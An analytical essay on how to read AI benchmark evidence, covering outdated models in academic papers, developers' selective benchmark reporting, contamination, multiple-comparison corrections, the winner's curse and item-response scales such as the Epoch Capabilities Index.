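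That result depends heavily on a guess about when models were tested. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse give a testing date. For the others, they generally assumed testing happened 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that state a date and test a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52, and at least a quarter had no gap. Authors who report their dates may be more careful about choosing models, so 3.52 could be too low for the literature as a whole. It is fairly safe to conclude that papers usually test models behind the best available, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

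Gringras and Salahshoor also assumed that papers that identify the model only as "ChatGPT" tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old version. When they instead inferred the version partly from the date, the median gap fell to 9.01.

The gap grew by 4.07 points per publication year (95% interval 3.75 to 4.45), with growth in every field examined. In late 2025 and early 2026, a paper's best model was still most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

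The audit estimates that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested, and the odds of an abstract doing so rose by about 23% a year. A doctor who reads only the abstract may see that AI fails at some diagnosis without finding out that the researchers tested a small model from two years earlier.

Gringras and Salahshoor also expected papers with negative conclusions to test weaker models than papers with positive ones, but found no such difference. The gap was 0.29 points smaller for the negative papers, with a 95% interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. This counts against the suspicion that sceptics pick weak models to get the answer they want.

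The lag still undermines negative conclusions more than positive ones. An old model's success at a task shows that language models can do it, and newer ones usually can too, but an old model's failure is only weak evidence about newer models. Even if positive and negative results are equally delayed, the literature as a whole is therefore too pessimistic. The size of this bias is unknown, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, and some of the reported failures might persist in the best current models.

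### The tests that developers advertise

Developers have the opposite incentive, which is to show the tests on which their models look good. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared for only one model. Even the most popular, a set of questions from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

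With so little overlap, a developer can leave out a test on which a rival does better, and few readers will notice. Baack and colleagues could not measure how often this happens, because outsiders cannot see the scores that developers choose not to publish. Some of the variety has innocent causes. About 28% of the benchmarks came out during 2025, so other developers had little time to adopt them, and a model that makes images needs different tests from one that writes code.

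The opening paragraph of OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. Lower scores, such as 72.6% on a test of computer use, come further down. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on that benchmark in the organisers' standard harness.

Selective reporting affects open problems in mathematics too. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint: "Successes are announced and failures are not." A company that announces ten solutions may have tried ten problems or ten thousand.

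The number of attempts is usually unknown, but in October 2026 it was reported. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372. The model had fully solved 63% of those, or about 234, which is 6% of all the problems posed. That is not far from the 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, especially as 3% of 68 is only two problems. Despite these similar success rates, the public heard about hundreds of solved problems in the first case and a benchmark that models nearly always fail in the second.

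### Are solved tests worth ignoring?

One argument for dropping solved benchmarks is that their scores no longer mean much. Fodor (2025) makes the best case for this claim in *Line Goes Up?*. Once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in training data, a problem known as contamination. Even without the exact questions, a model can learn patterns specific to the test from similar examples. Developers also choose designs and training methods partly by how well they score. Fodor compares this to coaching for an IQ test, which raises the score but makes it a worse predictor of performance on other tasks. If he is right, saturation may show mainly that developers have had time to work on a test, and tests they have not yet targeted would be the better guide to ability.

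He has evidence that this happens. On one science benchmark, GPT-4 got 65% of the publicly available physics questions right but only 26% of newly generated ones, though the new questions may also have been harder. In another study, researchers changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems, and scores fell by 1 to 9 percentage points. That suggests some memorisation, but the models kept most of their scores. Adding irrelevant information lowered scores more, by up to 65 points for some models and by 17 for o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length.

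Fodor was suspicious of FrontierMath too, because OpenAI had funded it and held at least some of the solutions. A second concern was that its problems have numerical answers, so a model can score a point without valid reasoning. Both concerns had some basis. Epoch AI confirms that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, and Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts. But Pantone also said that GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own. And inside access cannot explain why Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% on Tier 4, since Anthropic did not have OpenAI's access.

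The argument also doesn't justify giving solved tests no weight, because contamination weakens a success as evidence but doesn't necessarily make it worthless. Failures need similar caution. Fodor discounts high scores because developers optimised for them, yet he relies on failures from tests that researchers designed to be difficult for models. Much of his evidence comes from BERT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, but he extends the conclusion to reasoning models that he acknowledges were too new to have been evaluated properly.

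New problems of the same kind and difficulty, with answers that nobody has published, would decide the matter for a given benchmark. If high scores come from leaked questions or narrow training, they should collapse on the new problems. If they come from ability, they should mostly hold. (A statistical check can also help, by flagging models that do far better on one benchmark than their other scores predict.)

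First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, ran an experiment close to this in October. Five AI systems had 24 hours each to solve ten problems without human help. Thirty experts graded the anonymised solutions, and the organisers published the problems and the human solutions only after the grading. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, and ProofCouncil, a harness built on the same model, solved nine. The experts read the whole argument, so a lucky final answer would not have earned a point. Open problems protect even better against memorisation because they have no known answers, and 42% of the 372 results that OpenAI published come with computer-checked proofs. Astra's high score on FrontierMath Tier 4 therefore reflects real mathematical ability, even if contamination raised it.

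The same experiment had a different result for Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every solution from the system built on it contained major errors, and reviewers generally found the system less capable than the leading model of December 2025, ten months earlier. Yet Epoch had estimated in May that models with downloadable weights were only about four months behind on general benchmarks. Benchmark scores may overstate such models' abilities, as Fodor would predict. But this evidence comes from only ten problems and one system, and these models may be weaker at research mathematics than at other things.

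Contamination can also differ between fields. A model's success on new mathematics problems does not show that its high score on an old medical exam is free of contamination. Checking that would require new medical questions.

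## How much does a failure prove when the test was picked from many?

A critic who argues that a model lacks some capacity can usually choose among many tests of it, and the more tests the critic searched, the less a failure proves. The likelihood ratio measures how much the evidence proves. It is the probability of the evidence if the model lacks the capacity, divided by its probability if the model has it. Suppose a model with the capacity fails any given test 10% of the time, while a model without it fails 90% of the time. If the critic names one test in advance and the model fails it, the ratio is 0.90/0.10, so by Bayes' rule the failure multiplies the odds that the model lacks the capacity by 9.

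### Searching 20 tests for one failure

Now suppose the critic runs 20 independent tests of the same capacity and reports one that the model failed. A model with the capacity passes all 20 only 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}$), so the search turns up a failure 88% of the time. If the model lacks the capacity, a failure is practically certain. The ratio is then

$$\frac{1-0.1^{20}}{1-0.9^{20}}\approx\frac{1}{0.88}\approx 1.14.$$

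A reader who began at even odds should become 90% confident that the capacity is missing after the failure on the test named in advance, but only 53% confident after the failure found by searching. Even a short search weakens the evidence considerably. The likelihood ratio is 5.2 for a search of two tests, 2.4 for five and 1.5 for ten.

Publishing all 20 results changes the calculation because passes then count too. On these assumptions, each failure multiplies the odds that the model lacks the capacity by 9 and each pass divides them by 9, so one pass cancels one failure. One failure and 19 passes would be overwhelming evidence that the model has the capacity. Twelve failures and eight passes would favour the conclusion that it lacks the capacity by $9^4$, or about 6,600 to 1.

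This assumes that the 20 tests measure a single capacity. If they measure 20 unrelated skills, a failure on one test still favours the model lacking that skill by 9 to 1, however the critic found it, because the other results have no bearing on that skill. But searching through 20 tests gives the critic many chances to find a spurious failure. If the model lacks just one of the 20 skills, the tests will produce on average 0.9 failures that reflect the missing skill and 1.9 spurious ones, so about two thirds of the failures the critic could quote would be spurious.

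Real tests are rarely independent. If 20 tests always pass or fail together, they are effectively one test, so searching through them doesn't make a failure more likely and the ratio stays at 9. Most cases fall between this and full independence. If half of the 10% failure rate comes from a fault that affects every test at once, such as a harness without a necessary tool, the search finds a failure 68% of the time and the ratio is about 1.5. Correlation therefore makes a selected failure slightly better evidence, but it also limits how strong the evidence from a long list of failures can be. With a 5% chance of a fault that spoils every test, even 20 failures out of 20 can't favour "lacks it" by more than 20 to 1.

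Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, used a simulation to measure the effect of correlation between comparisons. Four simulated models of equal ability answered the same 400 questions, which allows six pairwise comparisons. If the comparisons had been independent, at least one would have shown a false difference 26.5% of the time at the usual 5% level. Because the pairs had models in common, the rate was lower, at 19.2%, but still nearly four times the nominal rate.

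### The lowest score of 20

The lowest of many test scores tends to understate a model's accuracy even when nothing is wrong with any of the tests. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 85% on each of 20 tests with 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, so the scores will differ by chance, and the lowest will be about 78% on average.

A model with a true accuracy of 85% has only a 3.9% chance of scoring 78% or less on a given test, so that score alone would count as a statistically significant shortfall at the usual 5% cut-off. But the chance that the lowest of its 20 scores is 78% or less is 55%. With 100 tests, the expected lowest score falls to between 75% and 76%. Larger tests shrink the effect. With 1,000 questions in each of 20 tests, the lowest score would average about 83%.

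Ranked lists of all kinds have this problem. In *Inference for Losers*, Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022) point out that estimates near the bottom of a league table are biased downward and those near the top upward. They simulated rankings of 50 American areas by how well children from poorer families there do as adults. The bias at both ends was large with noisy estimates based on families that had moved, but it almost disappeared with much more precise estimates from large samples.

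### Correcting for the number of tests

A multiple-comparison correction requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. It usually starts from p-values. Here, a test's p-value is the probability that a model would score at least this low by chance if it met some standard, such as 85% accuracy. A finding is a conclusion that the model falls short of the standard on that test, and it is false if the model meets the standard.

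The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false finding across all the tests. If a model meets the standard on every test and each test has a 5% cut-off, this probability is 64% for 20 independent tests. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) calculates that it is 99.4% for 100. The false discovery rate is the expected share of findings that are false, counted as zero when there are no findings. Keeping the family-wise error rate at 5% makes even one false finding unlikely, while keeping the false discovery rate at 5% allows a few false findings if there are many real ones.

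Suppose a critic runs five tests and gets p-values of .001, .004, .012, .2 and .6. Without correction, the first three count as findings at the 5% level. The table shows the cut-offs under three common corrections.

| p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| .001 | .01 | .01 | .01 |
| .004 | .01 | .0125 | .02 |
| .012 | .01 | .0167 | .03 |
| .2 | .01 | .025 | .04 |
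| .6 | .01 | .05 | .05 |

Bonferroni's method divides 5% by the number of tests and uses the result, here .01, as the cutoff for each test. Only the p-values .001 and .004 are below it, so the method gives two findings.

Holm's method also controls the family-wise error rate, but it loses fewer real findings. It compares the smallest p-value with .05/5, the next with .05/4, then .05/3 and so on, and stops at the first one above its cut-off. Here it gives three findings, because the third p-value, .012, is below .05/3 (.0167) and the fourth, .2, is above its cut-off.

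The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. It multiplies 5% by each p-value's rank and divides by the number of tests, then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its cut-off. That p-value and all the smaller ones count as findings, which again gives three. If the third p-value had been .02 instead of .012, Holm's method would have given two findings and Benjamini–Hochberg still three. An equivalent form, which *Incoherent Values?* (2026) applies to tests of language models' preferences, adjusts the p-values and leaves the cut-off at 5%:

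$$q_{(i)}=\min_{j\ge i}\frac{p_{(j)}\,M}{j},$$

where $p_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th smallest of $M$ p-values. For the five p-values here, the adjusted values are .005, .01, .02, .25 and .6.

Dozens of refinements exist. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares eleven strategies for AI evaluation alone and recommends the Šidák method for confidence intervals on small samples. Some refinements make little practical difference. The Šidák method, for example, would change Bonferroni's cut-off from .01 to .0102. The dependence between tests matters more. Bonferroni's and Holm's methods remain valid however the tests are correlated. The original Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee assumed independent tests, and later work extended it only to certain kinds of dependence.

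For the model with 85% accuracy, the Bonferroni cut-off across 20 tests is .0025. A score must then be 73% or lower to count as a finding, so the expected lowest score of 78% no longer counts.

Corrections can also change conclusions about real models. Mandujano Reyes compared six small models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, but only three did under Bonferroni's or Holm's method. One of those three depended on the choice of statistical model, since another equally defensible analysis put its p-value at .0034, just above the cut-off of .0033.

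The correction has to cover every comparison made, whether or not it was reported. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, illustrates this with nine models' scores on MMLU. Its demonstration highlights only the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking but corrects for all 36 possible pairs, since any pair could have been highlighted. Three of the eight gaps are then too small to be significant, including GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead of 1.3 percentage points over Llama 3 8B.

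### On how many tests does a model fail?

A claim such as "this model cannot plan" implies failure on most tests of planning, so a real failure on one test doesn't establish it. Researchers can use a partial conjunction test to check whether a model truly falls short on at least $u$ of $N$ tests. The statisticians Benjamini and Heller developed the method in 2008, and Dror and colleagues adapted it to language tasks to count the datasets on which one program outperforms another.

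The version based on Bonferroni's method sorts the p-values and calculates

$$p^{u/N}=(N-u+1)\,p_{(u)},$$

where $p_{(u)}$ is the $u$-th smallest. For the five p-values above, the results are $5\times.001=.005$ for at least one real failure, $4\times.004=.016$ for at least two, $3\times.012=.036$ for at least three, and $2\times.2=.4$ for at least four. The critic can therefore say, at the 5% level, that the model falls short on at least three of the five tests.

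The argument for three real failures starts by supposing that only two were real. At least one of the three smallest p-values would then have to come from the other three tests. The chance that any of those three tests would produce a p-value as low as .012 is at most $3\times.012$, or 3.6%. If fewer than two failures were real, the three low p-values would be even harder to explain.

The result is a lower bound on the number of real failures, and the chance that it is too high is at most 5%. The evidence on the other two tests is too weak to tell whether the model passes them.

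If the tests are independent, a version based on Fisher's method is often more powerful because it combines p-values that are unimpressive individually. In one example, Dror and colleagues compare two programs for analysing sentence structure on seven kinds of text. When each kind was tested separately, the difference was significant on only two, and the Bonferroni version could confirm a difference on only one. Fisher's version confirmed a difference on at least five. Most of the remaining p-values were between .08 and .17. Each is weak evidence on its own, but so many fairly low values are unlikely to occur together by chance.

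That extra power is risky when tests are correlated. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons with no real differences, 66 of them in two correlated groups. Fisher's version wrongly detected at least one difference in 23.4% of simulations, compared with 4.6% for Bonferroni's. Counting every p-value below .05 was wrong in 94.3%. AI benchmarks often share a harness, a grader or even questions, so the Bonferroni version is usually safer for them.

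### How large is the failure?

These corrections help decide whether a shortfall is real, but they don't correct its size. Because of regression to the mean, a test chosen for its low score tends to exaggerate even a real weakness. The same effect at the top of a ranking is called the winner's curse, because the option that looks best in noisy data tends to look better than it is. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) explain in *Inference on Winners* that the policy that did best in a first trial therefore tends to do worse in follow-up trials.

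In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the winner's curse on AI leaderboards, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark on which 173 systems had attempted 500 tasks. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and measured how far the score of the system that scored highest on each draw exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. After rescaling the average excess to the full benchmark, they concluded that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high.

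That error is small for someone asking whether AI can repair software, but large for someone asking which system is best. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. On an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks, the estimated inflation was 3.86 points, and halving it takes roughly four times as many tasks. For the same reason, when systems are equally good, those near the bottom of a leaderboard have scores that are too low.

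Sample splitting is the simplest remedy. An evaluator uses one part of the data to choose a test and another part to estimate the score on it. In the example of 20 tests, the evaluator could use 50 questions from each test to find the one with the lowest score. If the model's true accuracy was 85% on every test, that lowest score would average about 75%. On the other 50 questions from the chosen test, the model would average 85%, because luck on the first half has no effect on the second. If the model had a real weakness on that test, its score on the second half would stay low.

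Xu and colleagues checked their method by randomly splitting the tasks of each of 14 benchmarks in half, 200 times. They ranked the systems on one half and scored them again on the other. The leader's average score on the first half was off by 2.38 points, and their correction reduced the error to 0.73.

However, splitting the questions makes the scores noisier. With 50 questions instead of 100, the standard error rises from 3.6 to about 5 points, so the first half is more likely to pick out the wrong test. Repeating the process with different splits reduces the dependence on any one of them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, do this for prompts that developers have tuned on a benchmark. They fix a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly divide a separate set of questions in two. They use one part to decide how much weight each prompt gets and the other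 to score the prompts, then average the results over the splits. A critic who tries many prompts until a model fails could use the same procedure to estimate how badly it fails.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed an alternative called inference conditional on selection, which uses all the data. If a test was chosen because its score was the lowest, that score must be below the second lowest, so its possible values follow a bell curve cut off at the second-lowest score. The method estimates the true accuracy as the value that would make the observed score the median of this truncated curve.

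The correction is unstable when two tests are nearly tied for the lowest score. Suppose the lowest score is 78%, with a standard error of 3.6 points. If the next lowest is 85%, the corrected estimate is still about 78%, because there was little doubt about which test would score lowest. If the next lowest is 80%, the estimate rises to about 81%. If it is 79%, only one point lower, the estimate rises to about 86%.

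A version that uses p-values has a similar weakness, because strong evidence of a second failure makes the first harder to establish. According to *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024), the conditional method accepts the most striking finding only if its p-value is less than the significance level times the next smallest p-value. In the example with five tests, .001 would have to be below $.05\times.004$, or .0002. It isn't, so the method rejects a finding that Bonferroni's method easily accepts.

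Hybrid methods limit such extremes by combining the conditional approach with intervals wide enough to cover every option at once. In the noisy ranking of American areas, New Orleans came last, with a raw estimate that each year of childhood there lowered a poorer child's later income rank by 0.391 percentile points. The conditional method changed this to a gain of 0.206, with a 95% interval from −0.524 to 2.859, while Andrews, Bowen and colleagues' hybrid method gave a gain of 0.009, with an interval from −0.532 to 0.050. Last place was thus very weak evidence that New Orleans was harmful. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes, however, that hybrid intervals remain slightly wider than ordinary ones even when one option clearly stands out and no correction is needed.

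### Can a multilevel model replace the corrections?

Some statisticians think most of these corrections address the wrong problem. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that researchers rarely believe an effect is exactly zero, so they shouldn't worry much about falsely rejecting that hypothesis. They consider it a more serious error to get the direction of a difference wrong, or its size badly wrong. A model's true accuracy is almost never identical on two benchmarks, so the objection applies here too.

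They recommend fitting one multilevel model to all the results. Such a model estimates how much the groups really differ and pulls each group's estimate toward the overall average (partial pooling), more strongly where data are few. Bonferroni's method only widens the interval around an extreme estimate, whereas a multilevel model moves the estimate itself. If 20 benchmark scores vary no more than chance would predict, the model will move the lowest one most of the way back to the average.

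Gelman and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on coaching for a college entrance exam in eight schools, where the true effects differed only slightly. Uncorrected comparisons between schools found at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences were in the right direction. With the multilevel model, the figures were 5% and 89%. When real differences are large, the multilevel model can also detect more of them than a standard correction for the false discovery rate. It confidently separated more pairs of American states by mathematics score, because it estimated from the data that the states really do differ.

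For benchmarks, the approach assumes exchangeability, which means that an evaluator who hasn't seen the scores has no reason to expect a lower score on one test than on another. That is plausible for 20 similar arithmetic tests, but not for a mixture of chess, law and robot control unless the statistical model includes information about how those tests differ. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that such complicated structures need more work.

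Shrinkage also relies on a roughly correct assumption about how the true values are distributed. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey tested a common form of it on data about economic mobility in American neighbourhoods and found that it reduced the winner's curse without eliminating it. A multilevel model also requires all the scores, so a reader who sees only the one failure that a critic chose to publish has no other results to pool it with.

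### Failures that survive every correction

All these methods address results that arise by chance. Suppose people solve all 250 tasks in a test and a model solves only one, scoring 0.4%. If the model's true accuracy were 85%, the probability of such a result would be below $10^{-200}$. The result would stay statistically significant after correcting for however many tests a critic could have searched. Sample splitting also wouldn't expose a problem, because the model would fail both halves. Yet the cause of the low score could still be a missing tool, a grader that rejects the model's format, or a set of questions kept because similar models failed them.

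Not knowing how many tests a critic searched is therefore a much bigger problem for ruling out defects than for ruling out chance. On the 100-question test with the 85% standard, a score of 78% is low enough to be significant if the critic tried only one test. Bonferroni's method lowers that threshold to 73% for 20 tests, and only to 70% for 231, the number of benchmarks Baack and colleagues counted in a single year of model announcements. A score of 60% is therefore too low to blame on bad luck, even after a search that large. But a tiny p-value doesn't rule out a defect in the test. If one test in ten has a defect that makes a capable model fail, a search through 20 tests finds such a failure 88% of the time, and a search through 231 almost always does.

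Readers usually have to guess whether a search took place at all, and a moderate suspicion is enough to destroy most of the evidence. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the critic named the test in advance or searched 20 tests for a failure. The likelihood ratio is then

$$\frac{0.5\times0.90+0.5\times1}{0.5\times0.10+0.5\times0.88}\approx1.9,$$

which is much closer to 1.14 than to 9. The reason is that searching produces a reportable failure far more often than a single test does when the model has the capacity, so a published failure is itself a sign that someone may have searched.

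Selection can also happen within a single benchmark. Gelman and colleagues discuss a study in which 52% of the children of people rated "very attractive" were girls, compared with 44% for everyone else. They counted 20 plausible comparisons in the same data, from different ways of grouping the ratings and different rounds of the survey. The published p-value of .015 is well above the Bonferroni cut-off of .0025 for 20 tests. They accept that a classical correction is reasonable here because real differences in sex ratio are tiny. A benchmark with a dozen question categories and several scoring rules offers at least as much choice.

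Evaluators can also choose what to compare a model with. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that evaluators usually pick the competing models and often rescore those models themselves. It describes an attempt to replicate seven papers that reported better reasoning after a certain kind of training. The gains did not appear, because the papers had substantially understated how well the models did before training.

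A critic who finds a failure by searching can avoid much of this difficulty by treating it as a hypothesis and naming a new test of the same capacity before running it. Preregistration is a formal version of this practice. If the model also fails the new test, and the two tests don't share a defect, the second failure is 9 to 1 evidence that the model lacks the capacity, however long the critic searched for the first.

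## How can scores from different benchmarks be put on one scale?

A critic who names a new test in advance also has to decide what score on it would count as a failure. A score of 30% would be terrible on a school arithmetic test, but on FrontierMath Erdős it would be ten times the record. A sensible standard is the score expected from a model of that general ability on a test of that difficulty. Estimating that score requires putting model ability and test difficulty on the same scale.

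### Average accuracy and latent ability

Most published scores are based on classical test theory, which defines a model's capability as the average score it would get over many equivalent versions of the test. The score therefore depends on the questions as much as on the model.

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate ability and test difficulty together on one scale. It treats capability as a latent ability, an unobserved quantity inferred from a model's pattern of right and wrong answers. In the common version that Jo and Wilson describe, the probability that a model with ability $\theta$ answers question $i$ correctly is

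$$\Pr(\text{correct})=\sigma(a_i\theta-b_i),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_i$ is its discrimination, meaning how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

The two theories can give different results for the same answers. Suppose a test has ten questions with $b=0$, five with a discrimination of 2 and five with a discrimination of 0.5. One model answers only the high-discrimination questions correctly, and another only the low-discrimination ones. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but the best-fitting ability is +0.86 for the first model and −0.86 for the second, because the high-discrimination questions separate strong models from weak ones much more sharply.

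Jo and Wilson don't consider either theory correct in general. The average is a good summary for someone who cares only about these ten questions, but it is little help in comparing two models that were given different tests.

### One curve for 38 benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, because developers and evaluators often publish only the overall score. Their formula is

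$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)),$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which plays the part of discrimination. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it should score 27%.

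The team had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, since these do little to connect the benchmarks. A program set every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1, then adjusted them to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values.

The scores alone don't determine a unique set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, a commonsense test called WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, and all other values are relative to these.

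The fit is fairly good for such a simple formula. The predictions accounted for 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The average squared error implies that predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points.

The team also compared their scale with time horizons measured by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The team fitted a line on about 60% of the models that had both measurements and tested it on the rest, where capability on their scale accounted for 85% of the variation in log time horizon. When they repeated this with each of the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data, the median was 62%. The scale therefore predicts performance on another set of tests, but METR's tasks are mostly software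 tasks, so it may not predict performance at work.

GPT-4 scored 1.60 on this scale, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Among models that were the best available at release, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The estimate did not depend much on which benchmarks were included, since the median was 0.54 across 100 runs that each dropped some at random. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the estimate more, to 0.42.

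### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same curve for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The units differ because Epoch rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. In November 2026, Epoch changed how it fits the curve. The new method produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope, instead of a single best value. Álvarez and Barry (2026) explain in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

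Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows why the slope matters by comparing two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 points. The ARC-AGI puzzle test has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more index points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the same improvement takes about 35 points. A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability sharply for a short time and then saturates.

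Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record at 174. For a model at that level, the two curves predict 99.8% on ARC-AGI and 91% on WeirdML. GPT-6 Astra's 166 comes from an earlier fit, so the 8-point difference between the two models is approximate. Epoch refits everything when new data arrive, so a model's value can change even if nobody has retested it.

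Index points can be roughly converted to the paper's units. In the paper, GPT-5 is 0.7 or 0.8 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 to 16 index points a year. The record has risen somewhat faster since GPT-5, by 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 points a year.

### What happens to a hand-picked low score

On this scale, a switch to harder tests no longer makes a model look less capable. In the invented example of five benchmarks, the mean score fell from 50 to about 35 because evaluators replaced two solved tests with two hard ones. If all the slopes are 1, the rise in scores on the three tests used in both years, from 50, 30 and 10 to 78, 55 and 28, corresponds to a gain in capability of about 1.2 units. The scores of 10 and 5 on the new tests do not lower the estimate of the model's capability, because they reflect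 test difficulties 2.2 and 2.9 units above it.

Ho and colleagues' calculation includes MMLU, the school arithmetic test GSM8K and other benchmarks on which leading models have little left to gain. A score of 99% still shows that a model is far above a test's difficulty, but not how far, because scores change little near the top. On ARC-AGI, one more index point raises the expected score by about 5 percentage points in the middle of the curve and by only 0.2 points at 99%. Old tests are mainly useful for linking easier tests to harder ones. Older models scored in the middle range on them and also took somewhat harder tests, so those models' results can be used to work out how difficult the harder tests are. The same step is then repeated up to the newest tests.

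A low score on a hard test is then to be expected. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 mini an index value of about 142. The model scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. The difference in difficulty between the two tests may be enough to explain both scores, though someone could quote only the 19% to argue that the model cannot do mathematics.

Adversarial filtering also mostly affects a benchmark's estimated difficulty. ANLI's question writers revised their questions until a model failed, so ANLI gets a higher $D$ than it would have had without the filter, and the models' capability estimates stay the same. This correction is incomplete because each benchmark has only one difficulty, and ANLI was harder for models related to the one the writers worked against than for other models. Those related models will do worse than predicted even if they have no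 special weakness.

### Two residuals

A residual is the difference between a model's actual score and the score predicted from its estimated general ability. It is best measured in log-odds, where a score $s$ becomes $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$. This conversion straightens the S-shaped curve that relates capability to score, so each unit of capability adds the same amount to the log-odds on any given benchmark.

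| Predicted score | Actual score | Difference in points | Residual in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 12% | −3 | −0.26 |
| 85% | 30% | −55 | −2.58 |
| 99% | 97% | −2 | −1.12 |

The 30% score is much stronger evidence of a specific gap than the 12%, though a critic would probably quote the 12% because it is lower. The model that scored 12% was expected to fail most of the test and did only slightly worse than expected, whereas the model that scored 30% was expected to solve nearly all of it. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, the residuals correspond to shortfalls of about 1 index point for the first model and 12 for the second.

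Whether a residual is large also depends on how far scores usually fall from the curve. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) fitted a similar scale to 4,605 scores and estimated a standard deviation of 0.45 in log-odds for the residuals. By that measure, a residual of −0.26 is about half a standard deviation below the curve, and one of −2.58 is nearly six.

A critic can search for the lowest residual just as they can search for the lowest raw score. Across 41 benchmarks, even a model with no special weaknesses would have a lowest residual of about −1.0 on average. The residual of −2.58 is far lower, so it is very unlikely to be bad luck, though a missing tool or a faulty grader could produce it.

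Near either end of the curve, a few bad questions can look like a real weakness, as the last row of the table shows. If a model should score 99% but 2% of the answer keys are wrong, it will score about 97%. Its residual of −1.12 is over four times as large as the residual for the model that scored 12%.

The prediction of a model's score on a test should be based on its other tests. If the estimate of general ability includes the score being predicted, a poor result also lowers the prediction, which makes the shortfall look smaller. This matters most for models with few scores, and four can be enough for inclusion in the index.

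### New tests and perfect scores

Predictions for the newest tests are doubtful because nearly all the scores are low. Low scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where very different combinations of slope and difficulty fit almost equally well.

Suppose two models with capabilities of 2.0 and 2.5 take a new 100-question test and score 1% and 2%. The curve through those two points gives the test an estimated difficulty of 5.3. If the better model had answered one more question correctly, for a score of 3%, the estimate would be 4.1. One question moves the estimate by 1.2 units, more than two years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found.

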